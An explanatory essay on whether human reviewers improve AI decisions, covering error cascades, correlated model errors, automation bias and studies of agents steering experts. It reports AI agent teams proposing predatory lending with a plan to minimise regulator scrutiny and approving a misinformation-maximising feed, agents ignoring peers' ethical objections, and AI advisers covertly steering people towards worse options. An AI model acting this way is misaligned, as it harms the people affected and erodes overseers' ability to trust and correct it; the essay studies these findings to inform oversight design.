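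A system can also treat a technical failure as a decision. In Amar's first round of games, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, mostly because the output was cut off. The simulation counted each failure as an order for zero units. In a real chain, the next company could have read this as a fall in demand and cut its own production.

Information can also disappear before it reaches a person. An agent that compares ten offers and forwards one has rejected nine that the person approving the order may never see. Mitchell and colleagues note that, within a single agent, the parts that plan, execute and evaluate can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output.

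Anthropic measured a similar loss in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the failure was in the discussion. A person who read only the group's recommendation would have had no sign that anything was missing.

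Errors can also accumulate. If each system in a chain is right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent and never corrected by a later system, then a chain of four gives the right result 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a chain of 20 does so 36% of the time. Real systems are less regular, because some agents correct the errors they receive and others make them worse.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how errors in AI agents' inputs would affect the output of the whole system. They planted errors, measured how much each agent's output changed, and combined these measurements along every route through the system. For example, if a forecasting system passes on 90% of an error in its records and a buying agent passes on half of what it receives, 45% of the original error reaches the order. Across six ways of organising agents, the predictions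 had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

The method can also show where help is most useful. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the agent their model identified, accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no documents, while the system processed 16% more text. They tested documents rather than human reviewers, but the result suggests that where checks are placed matters as well as how many there are. They also point out that checking whether the final answer is right does not show which agents adopted an error and which corrected it. Someone who inspects only the final result may therefore see that the order is wrong without knowing which system to fix.

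People at earlier points can also introduce errors. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, describe cascade failures, in which several apparently trivial failures build into a larger one. They argue that people who check the data for a recommender system may make the problem worse. A clerk who confirms the stock counts but types 400 instead of 4,000 gives every later system a wrong number that a person has approved.

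### Agreement without independent judgement

The hospital group might ask a second AI system to check the first. Their agreement is reassuring only if the second system was unlikely to make the same mistake.

Systems built on the same model often make the same mistake. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. In forecasting, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model, so ten of them were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone.

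Buying the second system from another company helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The paper also found that the mistakes of more accurate models were more alike.

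Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. An AI reviewer may likewise approve a mistaken order because it shares the mistake.

Shared data causes the same problem even if the models are very different. Two forecasting systems that read the same admissions records will both count the ward twice. A clerk who telephones the ward has a source of information that neither system has.

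### A study of cooperating agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents keep one another's behaviour in check. They gave 12 tasks, each setting a business goal against an ethical one, to a single AI model and to a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks the agents acted as business consultants, and in two they wrote software. They scored both goals from 0 to 1. For the consulting tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

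In one task, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single Claude Opus 4.1 model rejected targeting the most profitable customers as predatory and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The AI team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans with automatic refinancing, with a compliance plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators.

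Another task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Across 50 runs of each arrangement, teams found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases of sepsis.

Single models refused some consulting tasks and received perfect ethics scores for doing so, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference between their scores and the teams'. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave an average ethics score of 0.38 to the teams' proposals and 0.72 to the single models'.

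The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent divided the task into narrow parts, and agents working on parts such as financial projections or web searches tended not to consider ethical constraints that the manager had left out. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work. One reviewer approved a plan to maximise misinformation in a news feed, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

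The problem varied between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single models and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14, because single models and teams improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues did not find a similar overall gap with two OpenAI models. Agents do not always behave worse in teams, but testing a single agent cannot show how a team will behave.

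Someone who approved only the final loan proposal would have read the compliance plan but not the emails in which agents objected. A person who checked how the manager agent divided the task could have restored the missing constraint before the other agents started work. Yet dividing up a task spends no money, has no legal effect and is easy to undo, so it would not need anyone's approval under the usual tests of significance.

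## The argument that people catch the machine's mistakes

The simplest reason for putting a person in the loop is that AI systems make mistakes and people can catch them. If the hospital group's forecasting system counts a ward twice, a pharmacist may spot the inflated order before it goes out. The argument has four premises:

- AI systems make errors.
- People notice some errors that the system misses.
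- They act on what they notice.
- They do not spoil more good decisions than they rescue.

Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, and the third depends mostly on whether reviewers have the powers and intentions that Sterz and colleagues describe. The second and fourth premises concern how well people judge a machine's output, which researchers can test on individual decisions with a known right answer, such as whether a recorded heartbeat is abnormal. Decisions with no single right answer need a different argument.

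### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of its decisions. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. The final errors are the ones the reviewer fails to correct plus the ones the reviewer introduces:

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a pharmacist reviews 2,000 forecasts. She corrects half of the wrong ones (c = 0.5) and overturns 3% of the right ones (f = 0.03). The table shows the results for a weak and a strong forecasting system.

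| | System wrong 20% of the time | System wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecasts before review | 400 | 100 |
| Errors the pharmacist corrects | 200 | 50 |
| Correct forecasts she spoils | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong forecasts after review | 248 | 107 |
| Final error rate | 0.124 | 0.0535 |

The same pharmacist, working with equal skill, improves the weak system's results but worsens the strong system's, because the strong system makes fewer errors for her to catch and more correct forecasts for her to wrongly change.

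Review lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, or equivalently if e is greater than f/(c + f). This pharmacist's break-even error rate is 0.03/0.53, or about 5.7%. For review to help when a system is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The ratio must exceed 19 at an error rate of 5%, and 99 at 1%.

General suspicion doesn't help. If there are only two possible answers and a reviewer overturns 30% of outputs at random, c and f are both 0.3, and the review lowers the accuracy of any system that is right more than half the time.

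The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. With the strong system, the pharmacist corrects 50 errors and introduces 57, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects would have done, on average, at least 1.14 times as much harm as those she introduces. A person's c and f can also change when the system improves, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot and the reviewer may trust the system more.

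### Faulty risk scores on a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence for the second and third premises comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. The fault fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw differed from those the model should have produced.

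*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores. The workers used the tool. Among cases that the correct score would have marked as mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and only 57% of those it marked by mistake.

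The hotline workers did better still when the fault made a case look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the social workers' visits to families in the underestimated cases led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% of the other visits, which suggests the hotline workers had picked the right families.

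De-Arteaga and colleagues think two things helped. Workers could listen to the call and open the original records, so they had the correct history even when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

The fault was often mild, and "error" here means that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have displayed. Even the intended score might have been a poor guide to a child's safety. The comparison also cannot show whether the workers improved more decisions than they made worse. To find that out, researchers have to measure how well the AI does alone.

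### People, AI systems and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (both measured as Hedges' g).

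The results behind the average split much like those in the pharmacist's table. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision.

One set of experiments shows the split clearly, because it kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and changed only the task:

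| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine. In the formula, these people have a high c and a low f. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its output, made no significant difference on average.

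The results varied widely between experiments, and most came from laboratory tasks that may not resemble real workplaces. But medicine seems to follow the same pattern. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or whichever of the two did better alone.

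Several recent trials look more favourable, but they compare people who have AI help with people who don't. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points when they checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. It also reduced their errors about the balance owed by 62%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a version of ChatGPT designed for collaboration scored 7 to 10 points higher on diagnosis than clinicians with conventional resources. These comparisons show that an AI can improve a person's work, but the argument for a human in the loop depends on showing that a person can improve the AI's work.

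### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it, lowers c. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot relies on cockpit warnings instead of looking for trouble. In an error of commission, a person acts on a bad recommendation, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient doesn't need.

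The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The last column below applies the formula to this 30% error rate.

| Readers' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied error rate after review |
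|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point. The inexperienced readers corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but changed about 20% of the right ones to wrong ratings, so their final ratings were considerably worse than the suggestions. Some of them may have recognised a wrong suggestion and replaced it with another wrong rating, which the formula does not count as a correction. Dratsch and colleagues invented the AI and chose its error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not how a real product performs.

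Readers in that experiment received a steady mix of good and bad advice. A hospital may face a harder problem if a reliable system fails, whether gradually or suddenly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each used an AI system to help classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

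The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants corrected 58% of the errors there. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by agreeing with every recommendation. The formula implies that they overturned at least 10% of the correct recommendations in that block, and 21% if they also caught every wrong one.

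Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the block where the system was reliable. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants, so they failed the second. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when asked directly about changes.

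The trial also tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing, in which half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. Forming a view first is meant to help people treat the recommendation as a second opinion. The technique did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first.

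Participants' first answers did not become less accurate over the four blocks, so in the last block they often gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. Their confidence in those first answers still fell, and faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

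The trial is limited because its system failed more abruptly than most real systems do, and participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. Experience made no difference to the outcome, so the presence of students does not explain it. The order of opinions also mattered little in *From Tool to Teammate*, where clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored a statistically insignificant 3 points higher than those who saw it second.

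Training does not remove automation bias either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Doctors given a version with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those given an error-free version. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, says the trial tested whether the bias persists among trained doctors when using the AI is voluntary.

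Doctors can also overlook available evidence that an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, and the doctors had enough information to discover this, but they still followed the AI's classification. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the doctors did not notice that either.

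People may miss an AI's mistakes partly because they have trouble rejecting bad advice from any source. In *Do as AI say*, doctors often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more hopeful trial, in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light showed the average rating from three other AI models. Machines were therefore doing much of the error detection, which would work less well on mistakes that those models share with ChatGPT.

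### Neglect of good advice

People also reject advice they should take, which raises f. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to abandon a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is still more accurate than the person. A milder form, "automation neglect", is giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy deserves.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a 2023 paper, found neglect among radiologists. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the case, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

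The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but on average became no more accurate. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists showed automation neglect, and they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they had read. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present before anyone looks, and the X-ray makes a radiologist 75% sure of it, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI reads the same image and also reports 75%. If its report were independent evidence, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, and the radiologist should be 90% sure. If the AI only detected what the radiologist had already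 seen, the radiologist should remain 75% sure.

A radiologist can make both mistakes at once. If neglect were the only mistake, any change of mind would be in the right direction but too small, so the AI could not make anyone worse off. Double counting can push a person too far or even the wrong way, so an informative prediction can reduce accuracy.

Fact-checkers made a different mistake in a second experiment, which Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the radiology paper, discussed in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true, and when it was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone. Moehring blames overconfidence, saying they acted as if their own information were much more accurate than it was. If the AI's stated confidence is accurate, overruling it is most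 likely to be a mistake in these cases.

The effect of an AI's help also varies between individuals. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five heart specialists with and without an AI that helps recognise a narrowed heart valve. One had low accuracy and hardly changed any decisions after seeing the AI's recommendations. The other four improved from 0.866 to 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers decided to analyse these four separately only after seeing the results.

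Radiologists accepted too much bad advice in one experiment and made too little use of good advice in another. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of diagnosis have mostly found automation bias and studies of forecasting have mostly found aversion, but this pattern doesn't explain the difference, because both radiology experiments involved diagnosis. The way the researchers presented the advice probably contributed to it. Dratsch and colleagues first built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then gave a single definite rating for each image. Agarwal and colleagues gave probabilities, which leave more room for a person's own view.

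### When people add accuracy

The radiologists did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which reduced their average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%. The AI had only the X-ray, so the radiologists, like the hotline workers when they listened to the call, had information the AI lacked.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a general account. In their model, the benefit of AI advice to a person is the value of whatever it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. A key quantity is the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They assume that people double-count the overlap, as the radiologists did, and find three patterns:

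- With low overlap, even people who double-count do better with the AI's advice.
- With medium overlap, advice from a weak AI makes people worse, while advice from a stronger one helps.
- With high overlap, advised people are never the best choice, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

In all three patterns, AI does best alone once it is capable enough, unless people get better at using its advice. Amin and colleagues derive this mathematically from their assumptions, so the result shows what follows from double counting but does not predict when a particular job will reach that point.

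If the model is right, a reviewer should seek information the machine hasn't used, for example by phoning the ward instead of rereading the admissions records. Conversely, Moehring proposes in the interview with Krass that developers could train AI systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using.

People can also add accuracy if they review only the cases that the AI finds difficult. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 AI-written sentences, each either accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. The pattern in the earlier experiments implied that adding people would make the AI less accurate.

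The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. They kept its answer when confidence was above 62%. For the other 280 sentences, they used the majority vote of people who had not seen the AI's answer. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so using the vote added about 30 correct answers and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

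The gain depended on people not reviewing the other 85% of the sentences, where they would have done more harm than good. Requiring a person to approve every answer would have removed the gain. The method also relies on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, so no one reviews the errors it makes confidently.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only showing them the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised their accuracy significantly. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. When people saw the verdict together with its reasoning, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged incorrectly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.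 In a larger test, showing the evidence alone brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar effect in a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI to identify skin conditions. Fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, but the effect was much weaker in people with clinical training.

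Showing people evidence no longer helped once they had more practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Sending difficult sentences to unaided people still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. The best design for a company's review process may therefore change as its reviewers learn, so testing it once may not be enough.

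People can also be least able to resist the AI on difficult cases, where they most need to. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that a similar method had sent to people because the AI's confidence was low. The AI was wrong on 76. The more successful of two kinds of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but did not significantly improve it on those the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

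People who are much worse than an AI at a task can still sometimes improve on its answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered quiz questions. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The best AI in the team for each question was right about three quarters of the time, but the teams were right 81.7% of the time. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both of the AI responses they had seen, so people contributed mainly by choosing between answers. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one, which may be why people who did poorly alone could still choose well between the AI responses.

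Another option is to divide the work between AI systems and radiologists so that neither checks the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their cases should go either to the AI alone, with no human in the loop, or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. In an editorial summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol also argue for separating the roles of AI systems and radiologists. They say the assistive approach has left doctors "stuck between distrust and dependence".

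### The dispute over doctors

Medical Economics reports that in an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, keeping doctors in or on the loop to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect such systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Two of the four have financial interests in AI companies, including one that offers health care.

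They rely on the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled and on comparisons between doctors and newer models. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies still found that doctors did as well as AI or better.

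The essay's conclusion does not follow from the AI's superiority alone. When a system is right 60% of the time, a reviewer helps if they are more than 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Doctors who rarely find the diagnosis themselves might still reach that ratio, as the quiz players did. The essay's case is much stronger for tasks where the AI is almost always right, because the required ratio is then very high.

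The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether people with chest pain would really want an AI to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That is a reason to want a doctor present, but it doesn't show that doctors would catch more errors than they introduce.

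An employer can measure this for its own reviewers. Planting known errors, as Neely recommends in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), measures c but not f, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. To measure f, the hospital group would also have to include forecasts it knew were correct and count how many the pharmacist changed. To estimate e, it could keep the system's original forecasts and compare them with what the wards used.

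## The argument that people keep human priorities in the decision

A pharmacist who catches a double-counted ward is correcting a factual error, but deciding how many spare vials the hospital group should keep requires a value judgment. With a larger reserve, fewer patients go without the antibiotic, but more vials expire on the shelf. An accurate forecast can show how many more vials will expire for each shortage prevented, but not whether preventing the shortage is worth the waste.

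The argument for having a person decide such questions has three premises:

- Many decisions turn on priorities as well as facts.
- People should settle those priorities.
- Putting a person in the loop ensures that they do.

The first premise is easy to accept. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, call such decisions underdetermined, because the evidence supports more than one defensible answer and the choice depends on the decision-maker's assumptions. The second premise doesn't depend on AI being inaccurate. Even if a system predicted demand perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much waste the hospital group will tolerate. The priorities would still be the staff's even if an AI learned them and applied them more consistently than the staff do.

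The third premise is the doubtful one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. Error rates can't test this assumption, because these decisions can have more than one defensible answer, and choosing one over another isn't an error. A test has to show whether the outcome depends on the person or on the agent.

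### A trial with coin flips

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a test at Anthropic and published it in October 2026. They asked 50 professional analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked for roughly an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming and data analysis, and then made a recommendation.

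The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a programme or treatment. They faced five choices, the last of which was the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options that the researchers contrasted for each choice. The last column below gives one interpretation of what was at stake.

| Decision | The two options | What the choice turns on |
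|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether land or money matters more |
| Comparison method | Compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for differences | Which statistical assumption is more believable |
| Farms covered | Farms that joined, or the full membership | Whose benefit the board wants to know about |
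| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | Whether a small farm counts as much as a large one |
| Recommendation | Extend the service, or end it | Whether the estimated gain justifies the cost |

The board had not defined "productivity". According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. The threshold was only 3% to 4%, so the choices could decide the result.

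For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. Had the agent chosen its own option, an analyst might have agreed with it simply because they think alike. An analyst who ignored the agent would match the coin flip half the time, so any agreement well above 50% reflects the agent's influence.

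On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose an option roughly 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to the agent's influence, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest effect.

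The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. The side it took raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off. The trial also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, and found an effect of 23 points that was even less certain (p = 0.110).

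This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because in an exploratory analysis the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This is probably because analysts drew sensible conclusions from estimates that the agent had already influenced. A manager who guarded only the final recommendation would have protected the decision that the agent directly influenced least.

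### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that no analyst suspected the agent had been assigned a side. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

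People also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students', even though the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

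Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot say whether their analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, an employer who interviewed the analysts would have found that they knew what they had chosen, could defend it and mostly considered it their own. Organisations usually treat a signature on a recommendation as proof of that kind of independent judgement.

### Making a decision and shaping it

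A person makes a decision if their choice determines the outcome. Anyone or anything that influences which options, measurements and arguments that person considers shapes the decision. The analysts made every decision in the trial, but the coin flips shaped most of them.

The definitions of a human in the loop do not detect this. The analysts were in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because no recommendation could be made without them. The questions they answered were also real queries in Chiodo and colleagues' sense, because a different answer would have changed the estimate. Both definitions concern the effects of a person's answer, but shaping happens before the person answers.

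Anthropic's economic researchers found that people using Claude Code decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This division doesn't fully protect human priorities, because decisions about "how" can involve them too. How to weight the farms looks like a technical detail, but it determines whether the board hears mainly about its small members or its large ones. In the hospital group, a forecasting system that minimises its average error treats ten vials too many and ten too few as equally bad. Few pharmacists would agree, but the person who approves the quantity may never learn that the system weights the two errors equally.

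Much of the agent's influence came from giving its view before the analyst had taken a position, which it did on 77% of the decisions. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, an effect that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, in which people's judgements shift towards the first number or proposal they are given. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and on 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

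### When following advice is reasonable

None of this shows that the analysts did badly, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Someone with no strong preference between two reasonable options loses little by taking an adviser's suggestion, as people often do with colleagues.

The agent also seems to have helped with the rest of the work. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The comparison is weak, since 55% of 11 is six people, and those who chose to work without AI may differ from the others in skill or habits. Still, the agent may well have reduced mistakes while settling the judgement calls, in which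 case a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would have approved nearly everything.

Expertise may help more with catching an agent's mistakes than with judgement calls, because checking can reveal an invalid solution but not a flaw in a defensible choice. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

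Following advice becomes a problem when the adviser has a different goal. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. In it, 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, they moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Depending on the version, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. Adding known manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. The choices were hypothetical, and a few participants suspected an ulterior motive, but most could not tell from the conversation whether the advice served them.

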